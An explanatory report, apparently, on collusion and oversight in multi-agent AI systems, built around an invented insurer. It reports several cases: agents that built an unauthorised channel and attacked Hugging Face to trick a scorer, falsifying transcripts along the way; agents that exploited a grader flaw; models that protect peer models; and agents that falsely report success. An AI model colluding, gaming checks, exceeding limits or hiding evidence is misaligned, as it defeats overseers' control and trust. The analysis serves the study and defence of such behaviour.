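*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* means that algorithms set prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can happen with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Fish and colleagues (2026) then studied the question experimentally in agents built on language models, and claim to be the first to do so. Companies could plausibly use such agents to set real prices because the agents can follow ordinary written instructions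 in many markets.

Laboratory markets are more uniform than real ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models and prompts, update them at different times and have different information. It studies which of these differences disrupt collusion, using a theoretical pricing model and experiments that can change one difference at a time. This approach also suits an analyst, since records from a live system rarely isolate a single difference. It would be a mistake to assume without testing that using two vendors' models prevents collusion.

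High prices alone don't establish collusion, because agents may price badly. A better test is to force one agent to cut its price and watch how the others respond. If they start a temporary price war and then return to the high price, their behavior looks like the strategy in the example. If they carry on as before, poor pricing is the more likely explanation.

The insurer's reviewers don't set prices or earn profits, so the analyst has to ask whether anything else gives them a reason to collude. If the company scores reviewers on speed and sends every split vote back for a second round, an objection slows down all three reviewers. If they can also see past votes, each has a reason to go along with the others. Without such a score, and without memory from one claim to the next, tacit coordination seems unlikely to start. Ma and colleagues list thirteen risks, including agents trading approval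 of each other's requests, but that isn't one of the five they simulated.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models by running thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found one another through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

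METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. This was deliberate collusion by the definition above. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Many took part despite recognising that the attack was out of scope.

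Two other mechanisms contributed. One appears to have been conformity. An agent's message, which Laurmaa quotes, acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent's stated reason may not have been its real one, though. The other mechanism was the agents' false belief that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores.

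OpenAI also describes agents adopting goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident happened under unusual conditions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI had also left off safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. The incident proves that large-scale collusion can happen, but its rate of 700 in 1,200 can't be used to estimate how often claims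 agents would collude.

It does suggest looking for agents that have been given impossible tasks. The insurer's goodwill agent would be in a similar position if its instructions required it to satisfy every complainant but a cap made that impossible. Such an agent needs a permitted way to stop and report the conflict.

Searching the records for lies would not have been a good way to detect this collusion. Agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, which has the same title as the report. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents were often unreliable. They also missed a small part of the communication, so the totals are approximate.

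### Cheats and whistleblowers in one group

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study in which agents had permitted communication channels. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures without cheating. They had a public board, direct messages and a library that automatically published every accepted proof.

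After about an hour, the group had solved 37 problems legitimately. One agent then got stuck and discovered a flaw in the grader. Its false proofs appeared in the library like any others, so agents looking for good technique found a way to cheat. Within half an hour, the grader had accepted solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

| Conduct | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without first refusing | 9% |
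| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected to the cheating or exposed it | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The 5% resemble the agent in Check Point's test. One of them reasoned that the warning against cheating "now appears to be a bluff" because its peers had cheated without consequences. The lack of consequences was real evidence, unlike the scripted reversals, because nobody was enforcing the rule. The agents also had a reason to hurry, since each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit.

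Nobody had told the 24% to police the others, but some audited the library and warned their peers, others staged a boycott, and several filed complaints through a feedback form. No person read the form during the run, and every problem still ended up with an accepted solution. An insurer that relies on honest agents to report dishonest ones has to assign someone to read the reports and give that person the power to stop payments.

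The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. All 100 agents used the same model, so the study also shows that copies of a model can behave very differently when their histories differ.

### What R4 could cost the insurer

The damage the invented insurer's reviewers could do by copying depends on whom they copy. If two always copied the third, the vote would be no better than one reviewer, and 10% of bad claims would pass it. If all three deferred to the assessor, the vote would stop no bad claims, because the estimate assumes the assessor proposes paying every one.

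| What the reviewers do | Bad claims a year that win the vote | Yearly loss if the monitor catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone, with the shared errors already found | 50 | $50,000 |
| Defer to the assessor on one bad claim in 20 | 98 | $98,000 |
| Always copy one of their number | 100 | $100,000 |
| Always defer to the assessor | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the second row, 50 bad claims pass because reviewers defer to the assessor, and 5% of the other 950 pass because of shared errors. Occasional deference to the assessor therefore lets through about as many bad claims as constant copying among the reviewers. The easiest precaution against R4 is probably to hide the assessor's recommendation until all the reviewers have voted.

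The reviewers might also protect the assessor for its own sake. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on a study from two Californian universities that tested seven leading models. It suggests that an agent supervising others may not assess them accurately if it thinks a poor review could get them shut down. If the insurer uses the reviewers' votes to decide whether to replace the assessor, it shouldn't tell the reviewers that it does so.

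### Tests that tell the explanations apart

An analyst can run four kinds of test without access to a model's internals. Each compares two versions of the system on the same cases, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the result.

*Cutting or delaying a channel.* The insurer reruns its 500 planted claims without other agents' notes on each claim. In the invented example, the three reviewers again jointly miss 20 claims. If they had been deferring to the assessor on one bad claim in 20, that alone would have caused about 25 joint misses in the normal stream, and most of those should have disappeared in the rerun. The 20 joint misses therefore look like shared errors, and the beta factor stays at 0.4. A real rerun would differ by a few claims through chance. Removing notes can also remove honest information, so if misses rise, the analyst should read the notes before drawing a conclusion.

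Delaying communication works when agents eventually need to talk. Each reviewer records a verdict, then sees the others' verdicts and votes again. Reviewers who switch towards the majority without citing anything new in the documents are conforming, but if they switch because another reviewer points to a wrong date, the discussion is working as intended.

The analyst replaces one member of the group with a scripted agent, as Check Point did, and varies only that agent's conduct. At the insurer, the scripted assessor could recommend payment on half of the planted claims and refusal on the other half, then swap the halves. A reviewer that judges the documents will miss about the same share whether the assessor recommends payment or refusal. A test for tacit coordination needs to keep the scripted agent in place for many rounds, because the others may take time to respond to a partner that has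 stopped coordinating.

The analyst should compare how agents behave together with how each behaves alone. Ma and colleagues had their models review the contract alone in 90 runs, to find out how well each could do without the surrounding workflow. Any gap between the two settings comes from the interaction or from the routing and deadlines that go with it. The analyst should keep the deadline and documents the same in both settings, or the comparison will measure the effects of changing them instead.

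*Agreement beyond what the evidence explains can be a sign of copying or collusion.* High agreement proves little by itself, because competent reviewers should agree on easy claims and similar reviewers will also share errors. Repeated solo runs give a fairer baseline. If three reviewers miss a particular claim in shares a, b and c of their solo runs, and they decide separately when run together, all three should miss it in a share a × b × c of the joint runs. For a difficult claim that each misses in 80% of solo runs, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If all three miss it in 90% of joint runs, their verdicts are not independent. Adding up the expected shares over all claims gives the expected number of unanimous misses per joint run.

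Unlike the average miss rate, this calculation accounts for some claims being harder than others. It cannot detect coordination that needs no contact during the run. For example, if copies of one model tend to favour other copies, they may also do so in the solo runs, and the baseline will then already include that tendency.

### Why a clean result proves little

Finding no collusion is more reassuring when the test was more likely to reveal it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that some agents would collude in operation, and that the test would expose such agents 30% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of collusion falls to 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%. If the test would expose them 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. These figures are invented, and few analysts could defend a detection rate as high as 95%.

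Collusion may need particular conditions, so a test can miss it. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the Hugging Face message board were ones that no model had solved. A test of the same agents on solvable tasks might have found no collusion. In the insurer's test, reviewers can simply refuse any of the 500 planted claims, with no backlog and no penalty for disagreeing, so the claims put no pressure on anyone to collude.

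Coordination can also take time to develop. OpenAI traces the first unauthorised message to 12 May, about two months before the attack. A test that resets the agents' memory after each claim would miss coordination that develops over several claims.

Finally, the evidence may not look like collusion. Check Point's agent left no record of its teammates' influence. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, apparently while trying out ways to hide their cheating. Even accurate records don't help if nobody recognizes their significance. An OpenAI team noticed activity on a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know that the board existed.

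The insurer can therefore say that it found no copying on 500 planted claims under normal conditions. This result makes frequent deference to the assessor unlikely for now, but it doesn't cover a new model, a new performance target or a month with twice the usual claims. The insurer should repeat the test after any such change.

### Isolation or open channels

Researchers and developers disagree about whether agents should be able to talk to one another. The case for isolation is that agents cannot copy each other's verdicts if they cannot see them, and an agent that finds a way to cheat cannot teach it to 99 others. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident with stricter isolation, more monitoring, and training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

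The DeepMind researchers argue against relying on isolation. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they warn that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, and they recommend providing channels that agents will want to use and people can audit. They also propose rules that agents help make, with penalties that increase for repeated violations. The Next Web traces this approach to Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. In the DeepMind study, the library that spread the cheating also allowed honest agents to discover it.

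The Hugging Face agents built a channel that nobody had given them, but the lack of a legitimate one may not have been the reason. OpenAI believes the habit began when models carried over behaviour from training in which they were allowed to collaborate. The agents' impossible tasks gave them a further reason to look for help. If these were the main causes, a permitted channel might not have stopped them from building their own.

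The DeepMind result also supports openness less strongly than it first appears to. Open channels let 24% of the agents object, but they also spread the cheating, and the objections saved none of the 34 problems. As a case study, it can't show how many agents would have cheated if each had worked alone. The strongest argument for open channels is that isolation can fail without anyone noticing, whereas an open channel at least gives people messages to read.

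An organisation can set different policies for different agents. The insurer should isolate its reviewers until they have voted, because they are useful only if they judge separately. Its three paying agents, however, need a shared ledger of their payments. Every agent should also have a way to report a suspicious claim or an impossible instruction to a named member of staff who can act on it.

Information can still pass between the reviewers through the customer file, which they need to do their work. The insurer can withhold other agents' notes on the current claim and label older notes with their author and source. An unverified remark from last year's claim will still reach all three reviewers, and the label helps only if they take it into account.

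## What monitoring misses

About 50 bad claims a year win the insurer's vote, so anything that prevents those losses has to happen afterwards. The $28,000 estimate covered this stage with a single figure, the monitor's 80% catch rate. But a monitor only raises alerts. Before an alert can save the company $5,000, five things have to go right:

1. The system records the payment.
2. The record makes sense to whoever reads it, whether a person or a program.
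3. The monitor flags the payment.
4. Somebody reads the alert before the money has gone.
5. That person can stop the payment, and does.

The chance of preventing the loss is the product of the five chances:

P(prevented) = P(recorded) × P(intelligible) × P(flagged) × P(read in time) × P(stopped),

where each chance assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time prevent only 59% of losses. The paper estimate used 80% for the third step and 100% for the other four. Even the 80% may be the wrong number, because the formula needs the monitor's catch rate on payments that have already fooled the reviewers.

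For audits of AI agents, Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly multiply the chance that the auditor catches a fault by the chance that anyone reports it, counting only faults that leave usable evidence. In one of their examples, an internal team checks an agent with a second agent from the same model family. The second agent catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of those, so 5.9% of the missed faults are reported. These inputs are assumptions, and other values they tried gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

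### Why most alerts are false

Only 3.9% of the alerts from the insurer's monitor are true, even though it flags 80% of wrong payments and 1% of good ones. The company makes about 99,000 good payments a year and 50 wrong ones, so the monitor raises about 990 false alerts and 40 true ones.

This is the base-rate problem. Let π be the share of payments that are wrong, t the share of wrong payments that the monitor flags, and f the share of good payments that it flags. The share of alerts that are true, known as precision, is

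precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

At the insurer, the base rate π is about 0.05%, so false alerts far outnumber true ones. Raising the true positive rate t from 80% to 100% would increase precision, the share of alerts that are true, only from 3.9% to 4.8%. Keeping t at 80% and cutting the false positive rate f from 1% to 0.1% would increase precision to 29%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the share of hijacked sessions affects the reliability of detectors that read the records of finished agent sessions. These detectors look for signs that an attacker's planted instructions have taken over the agent. One simple detector flagged 77% of the hijacked sessions and 19% of the others. About half of the test sessions were hijacked, so four out of five alerts were true. If 2% of sessions are hijacked,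 the same detector raises 12 false alerts for every true one. At that rate, two versions of a monitor built on a language model did no better, with about 13 and 18 false alerts per true one.

A vendor's precision figure can therefore be accurate and still mislead the buyer. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied its own share. An analyst should ask the vendor for t and f, then put the organisation's own π into the formula.

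The false-alert rate f can also change. The simple detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. The insurer might see something similar after a big storm, when many honest claims look unusual. Its 1% rate could then be too low for the month when staff are busiest.

Near-perfect test results deserve some suspicion too. One detector that read the full text of each session raised no false alerts in the main test. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to traces left in the text by the program that generated the artificial sessions.

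### From 5.6 wrong payments to 38

The insurer's staff can read 500 of the 1,030 alerts. If they choose at random, they read about 19 of the 40 true ones. That leaves 31 wrong payments a year, even though the monitor performs as its designers promised.

It may not perform that well. Suppose the monitor runs on the reviewers' base model. To find out what this does, the insurer takes the 25 planted claims that won the vote in its earlier test, lets the payments appear in the payment record and blocks the transfers. The monitor flags four of the five claims that only two reviewers had missed, which fits its 80% rate. But it flags only eight of the 20 that all three had missed, or 40%. Twenty claims is a small sample, but the invented example takes the 40% as correct:

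1. Of the 50 wrong payments a year, about 40 are shared misses and ten are not.
2. The monitor flags 16 of the 40 and eight of the ten, which makes 24 true alerts.
3. It still raises 990 false alerts, so staff read 500 out of 1,014 and find about 12 of the 24.
4. About 38 wrong payments remain, at a cost of $190,000 a year.

The estimate on paper of 5.6 wrong payments and $28,000 was based on the monitor and its readers stopping 80% of wrong payments. They stop 24%, because the monitor flags 48% of wrong payments and the readers read 49% of those flags.

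The table shows what different changes to the invented system would achieve.

| Change | Wrong payments that remain each year |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| The monitor catches 80% of the shared misses too | 31 |
| The monitor flags 0.5% of good payments instead of 1% | 27 |
| The monitor catches every wrong payment | 26 |
| Staff can read 1,000 alerts instead of 500 | 26 |
| The monitor catches 80% of the shared misses too, and staff can read every alert | 10 |

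Halving the false alerts helps almost as much as doubling the number of alerts staff can read, and is probably cheaper. A perfect catch rate would still leave 26 wrong payments, because staff would see at most half of the alerts.

Staff could also do better than choosing alerts at random by starting with those a program ranks as most suspicious. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. For the same amount of human reading, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language model acting as judge. But the insurer should be careful about which monitor's ranking it uses, because a monitor with the same weaknesses as the reviewers will tend to put the problems they both miss near the bottom of the list, where staff won't read them.

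Using a different model for the monitor might help, within the limits already found for mixing models among reviewers. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), monitors that are themselves agents inherit the reliability limits of the agents they watch, while monitors made of fixed rules can offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure. The paper describes designing monitors that fail independently of the agents as a key unsolved problem.

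### The people who read the alerts

The figure of 38 assumes that staff recognise every wrong payment whose alert they open. But they would open about 42 alerts for each wrong payment, and anyone doing that all year is likely to start closing alerts quickly. If they recognised only 70% of the wrong payments they saw, about 42 wrong payments would remain instead of 38.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes several ways this kind of work wears down human attention. People who have to approve an agent's steps repeatedly develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at them. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. At the insurer, a reader who opens an alert and sees three approvals beside it is exposed to both biases.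 Reid and colleagues add that people who mostly watch machines slowly lose the skills they need to judge the machines' work.

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes an extreme case of alert overload. When a system sent thousands of alerts a day to reviewers monitoring health data for unusual events, they abandoned the alerts and went back to inspecting the data by hand. They then missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in data that the screen did not show first. They also couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or a badly configured system. The insurer's staff face far fewer alerts, so the case illustrates the risk of overload but can't be used to estimate how often they would err.

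Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum alert load for each reader. If alerts exceed it, the organisation slows the system down, pauses low-priority agents or adds people. The insurer already has twice as many alerts as its readers can handle, so it must decide what to do with payments whose alerts go unread. If it releases them, the alerts do nothing to prevent wrong payments. If it holds every flagged payment until somebody reads the alert, it stops all 24 flagged wrong payments, but about 500 honest claimants a year never get their money.

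An alert is useless if the person reading it cannot act on it. Reid and colleagues want human overseers to be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken effect. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, lists badly placed approval points, workload and incomplete information among the factors that weaken human review. It therefore treats that review as another control whose timing and effectiveness need direct testing.

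### Records with gaps and records that change

A monitor cannot flag a payment that is missing from the record, and a record can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared what agents claimed in more than 11,000 runs with what had happened in the software they were using. False claims of success made up 3% of failures in one simulated customer-service setting and 45% to 48% in others. Among coding agents that stated how their task had ended, the figure was 76%. If the insurer's complaints agent writes "duplicate payment cancelled" and the cancellation never went through, a monitor that reads the agent's notes will find nothing wrong, but a program that compares the notes with the bank's list of transfers will find the error.

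Some agents can also change the records that a monitor relies on, as a few did with their own transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could alter it without anyone noticing:

- Grade 0 is the agent's own account of what it did.
- Grade 1 is a log that the agent cannot edit, although the company operating the agent or the provider hosting it could.
- Grade 2 is a log with signed entries and an outside witness, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it later. The provider could still have invented an entry before signing it.
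- Grade 3 adds a protected computing environment that proves which program produced each entry. An attacker would have to compromise the environment itself.

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If the insurer's goodwill agent writes the reason for each payment into the payment record, that field is grade 0, however well the company protects the rest of the database. The company can often reach grade 1 by having the payment software write the entry instead of the agent.

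A record that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an organisation that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, its program had stopped at exactly the maximum size it was set to read. Each of those records correctly described the first part of a page, and checking a signature would not have shown that the rest was missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation was complete, what population it came from and what it left out. The insurer's payment record, for example, should state whether it includes cheques that staff send by hand.

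The alerts also need protection from tampering. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that somebody could use a lightweight detector to find failing runs and discard them without reporting them. It recommends treating the alerts as part of the audit trail, so that removing or filtering them leaves a trace.

### Scattered reasoning and failures without a culprit

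Even a complete record can be hard to understand. According to Reid and colleagues, the planning and discussion behind a decision are spread over many agents' contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. To work out why the insurer paid a claim, an employee may have to read the assessor's proposal, three verdicts, the notes in the customer file and the payment entry, each of which could look sensible alone.

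Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. Developers report that this written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, although it may not match the strategy the model follows.

Tracing a failure to its origin is harder than noticing it. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method for finding the decisive error in an agent system's records. On hand-crafted test records, its best version named the right agent 73.0% of the time but the exact step only 29.1% of the time. On algorithm-generated records, the figures were 68.0% and 46.0%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was also better at identifying the agent than the step. It also notes that longer records make the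 origin more ambiguous. Newer models may do better, but for now an automated statement that "reviewer B caused this at step 14" is a lead that still needs to be checked.

Sometimes no single step is decisive. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which the harm arises from many actions that were each reasonable. They distinguish it from failures of attribution that come from poor records or the difficulty of reading them, which an organisation can reduce. R2 is a case of diffuse causation, because three permitted payments together exceed the yearly cap.

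A monitor that judges payments one at a time would flag each of these three about as often as any other good payment. If it flags 1% of good payments, the chance that it flags at least one of the three is about 3%. Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which person is accountable for which outcome, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding an agent at fault afterwards.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure in a multi-agent system can have several legitimate interpretations, and objects to the usual tests because they assume that a single step is to blame. Language models did well in its own test, which put the same question to them several times and compared their answers with a range of expert views. This result is more hopeful than *FALAT*'s, but it answers a different question. A model may be good at listing plausible causes,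 which helps an investigator, and still be unable to identify which one to fix first.

### A model that audits the records

Ma and colleagues tested whether an agent could audit the record of a finished workflow. They gave it the company's policies and permissions but no hint of which failure to look for, and required it to cite the recorded steps behind every finding. Of the 100 runs, 44 contained the failure that the workflow was designed to provoke, which the table calls a planted failure. Each model audited every run once.

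| Model running the auditor | Planted failures found, of 44 | Runs with a finding among the 56 without a planted failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 22 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 | 10 |

Some of the 33 runs were flagged correctly, because a run without the planted failure can contain a different one. Ma and colleagues checked four of the findings against the original records and confirmed a real problem in each. In one, an agent told a customer that several concessions were in place, but no record showed that anyone had carried them out. The researchers later read all 30 additional findings from 100 runs of repaired workflows and judged 28 to be real problems. They were assessing their own tool, so an outside check would be useful.

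A true finding about a minor problem, though, takes staff as long to read as a false one. If the insurer had an auditor read every payment, and it commented on more than half of the runs without the target failure, its comments would overwhelm the staff. The insurer might do better to give it only the 1,014 alerts. Ma and colleagues' auditor took about seven minutes per run, so this would take roughly 120 hours of computing time a year.

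Grok scored low because it issued commands to inspect the record, waited less than a second, and reported that the run was clean before the results had arrived. Yet 97 of its 100 reports were in the correct format, so a company that checked only the format of its auditor's reports would have noticed little. Planting a few failures for the auditor to find would have exposed the problem quickly.

How an auditor reports its findings also affects how easily people can check them. Under the full procedure, 80 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 81 findings had citations that led to the right steps in the record. With a short prompt and no required format, the same model noticed almost all the planted failures, but only 42 of its 87 findings had fully traceable citations. When given a simple map of which agents had exchanged what, the auditor finished 26% faster than with no map and still found all 44 failures. Such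 a map might also save human readers time, although Ma and colleagues did not test that.

### Measuring a monitor's real strength

The insurer's 80% describes one step out of five, on payments that may not resemble the ones that matter. An analyst can replace it with measurements of the whole chain:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Planted errors stopped | Send known wrong payments through the live process and count those that a person stops |
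| Time to detection | Time each planted error from payment to intervention, and compare this with the moment the money becomes unrecoverable |
| Reader load | Record alerts per reader, the age of unread alerts, the time spent on each and the share on which readers act |
| Overlap with the reviewers' misses | Run the monitor on claims that won the vote, counting unanimous and split votes separately |
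| False alerts | Count flagged good payments, in quiet months and in busy ones |

The planted errors should look like ordinary payments to the monitor and the staff, and they should arrive during normal work. If the monitor flags a planted error but nobody reads the flag, that counts as a failure. If few errors are stopped, the insurer can see where each of the others got through and decide whether to spend money on the monitor, on more readers or on faster ways to block a transfer.

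Average detection time can be misleading. If transfers go out every evening and staff read most alerts within an hour, but don't read Friday's until Monday, the average may look acceptable even though every wrong payment made on a Friday gets through. A more useful measure is the share of planted test errors that staff stop before the money goes out.

Ghanem and Al-Bander insist on reporting the false-alert rate next to the catch rate, because a monitor can catch everything by flagging everything. The figures on reader load also need to be reported with a second figure. If staff act on fewer alerts this month than last, there may be fewer wrong payments, or the readers may have stopped paying attention. The insurer can tell which only from the planted errors, because it knows how many of those there were.

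## Testing the whole system when failures are rare

The insurer estimated 38 wrong payments a year by multiplying separate measurements of the vote, the monitor and the staff. To find out whether these parts behave the same way together, it has to test the assembled system with every agent configured as it will be in operation. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues write that failures between agents often need time to develop and spread, so a test made of single questions and answers will generally miss them.

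Testing the whole system is hard because test conditions differ from real operation and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any practical number of runs.

### What makes a test believable

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues judge a test by its validity, meaning whether it measures what it should and supports the conclusions people draw from it. They distinguish five kinds, given here with examples from the invented insurer:

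- Content validity: the test covers the relevant cases. If none of the 500 planted claims has a new invoice layout, they can't reveal R3, the misread template.
- Criterion validity: the result agrees with a trusted standard or a real outcome. The insurer could compare the miss rate on planted claims with what investigators find when they reopen a sample of paid claims.
- Construct validity: the measurement captures the quality of interest. The number of alerts that staff close in a day measures their speed, not their judgement.
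- External validity: the result holds in other settings. Reviewers that do well with no backlog may do worse after a storm.
- Consequential validity: the test takes account of what happens if people rely on it and it is wrong. A false pass matters more if the company then dismisses the staff who read alerts.

Any single test is likely to be weak on some of these, so Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation use several kinds of test, in stages that gradually increase its exposure to harm. The organisation starts with simple simulations, moves to an isolated copy of the system with realistic constraints, then runs a small pilot, and finally deploys the system fully with monitoring. If one stage's results contradict the previous stage's, the organisation should find out why before continuing.

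### Five kinds of test

| Test | What it shows | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the real agents behave together in an artificial environment | Building the environment and repeating the runs | It leaves out messy inputs, extra tools or long periods of operation |
| Fault injection | Whether the system contains, amplifies or recovers from a particular fault | The number of combinations of faults and places | It covers only faults that somebody thought of |
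| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | That a failure is possible, and what triggers it | Skilled people's time | Testers mistake a weak attempt for a strong system |
| Shadow running beside the existing process | How the agents handle today's real inputs | Running two processes and settling their disagreements | Nobody reacts to the agents' decisions, so knock-on effects are missing |
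| Limited release | What happens to real customers | Some real harm, and extra supervision | The extra supervision hides faults |

Making a simulation more detailed doesn't always solve its problems. Reid and colleagues point out that a more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general but be harder to match to a particular deployment.

Red teams for multi-agent systems can give agents contradictory goals, withhold information from some of them or insert a malfunctioning agent. Developers under a deadline have little reason to look hard for failures, so Reid and colleagues want the red team to be independent or to be rewarded for serious testing.

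In a shadow run, the insurer's agents would process the same claims as its existing staff, but only the staff's decisions would take effect. A three-month run would include about 250 bad claims. It would test the vote well but would be a poor test of R2, the breach of the yearly cap, because claimants would not receive the agents' payments and so would not complain about them and go on to the next agent.

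A limited release would include those reactions, but it may be too small to reveal much. If the agents handle 5% of claims for six months, they will receive about 25 bad ones. At the 5.0% rate found earlier, there is a 28% chance (0.95^25) that none of the 25 wins the vote, in which case the release would reveal no problem with the vote.

Pilots also tend to have more human supervision than the final system. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) notes that companies that let an agent act alone after enough human-approved runs have measured the failure rate with human review, but need the rate without it. The insurer can reduce this problem by recording the agents' proposals before anyone corrects them.

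### Faults put in on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault at a chosen point and following its effects. Engineers have long used it on hardware and networks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies a version called chaos engineering to AI agents. Chaos engineering grew out of Netflix tools that caused failures in the company's running systems to check whether those systems could withstand them.

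Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework lists six faults to inject, such as a delayed response or a corrupted intermediate result, and five kinds of boundary, such as handoffs, memory and tools. Testing each fault at each boundary takes 30 tests. Testing every pair of faults at two different boundaries takes another 360. Each test also needs repeating because agents can behave differently from run to run. At 20 repeats, the pairs alone take 7,200 runs.

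Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Their software intercepted a message between agents, then dropped, delayed, duplicated or altered it. They also checked that each fault had reached its target. In some runs the work ended before the fault could take effect, and counting those runs as successes would overrate the system.

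Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, because the message still looked normal. The faults were introduced deliberately, so these numbers don't measure how often messages go wrong in practice.

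The layout of the system affected the result far more than the choice of model. In a flat layout, 53.0% of tasks succeeded despite a fault, compared with 3.3% in a sequence of agents and 3.2% in a hierarchy. The flat layout helped mainly when agents had another route to the missing evidence. Zhou and colleagues also added ways to recover evidence, but these failed if the same fault affected every route. The insurer has this weakness in R3, where all the agents depend on one document tool.

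Bad data also seems harder for agents to handle than a tool that doesn't work. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes tests that changed what a tool returned to an agent. Across five agent configurations, the average pass rate was 92% for faults in running the tool, but about 48% for faults in the quality of its data. Each combination of agent and fault had only ten runs, but the gap is large. A team that tests only crashes and delays would overestimate how well its agents handle faults.

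Testing software can also leave gaps. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injects faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, but doesn't yet cover memory or coordination. If the insurer used this tool, it would have to test separately how the system handles false notes in the customer file.

### How much a clean result proves

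Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the bound the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers have the same problem with complications that haven't happened yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from 1995 to report an upper bound on the risk of such complications, because seeing none doesn't mean there is no risk.

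| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. It isn't an estimate of the actual rate, which may be much lower. But a company that lets an agent work alone after ten clean runs can't rule out that the agent fails a quarter of the time.

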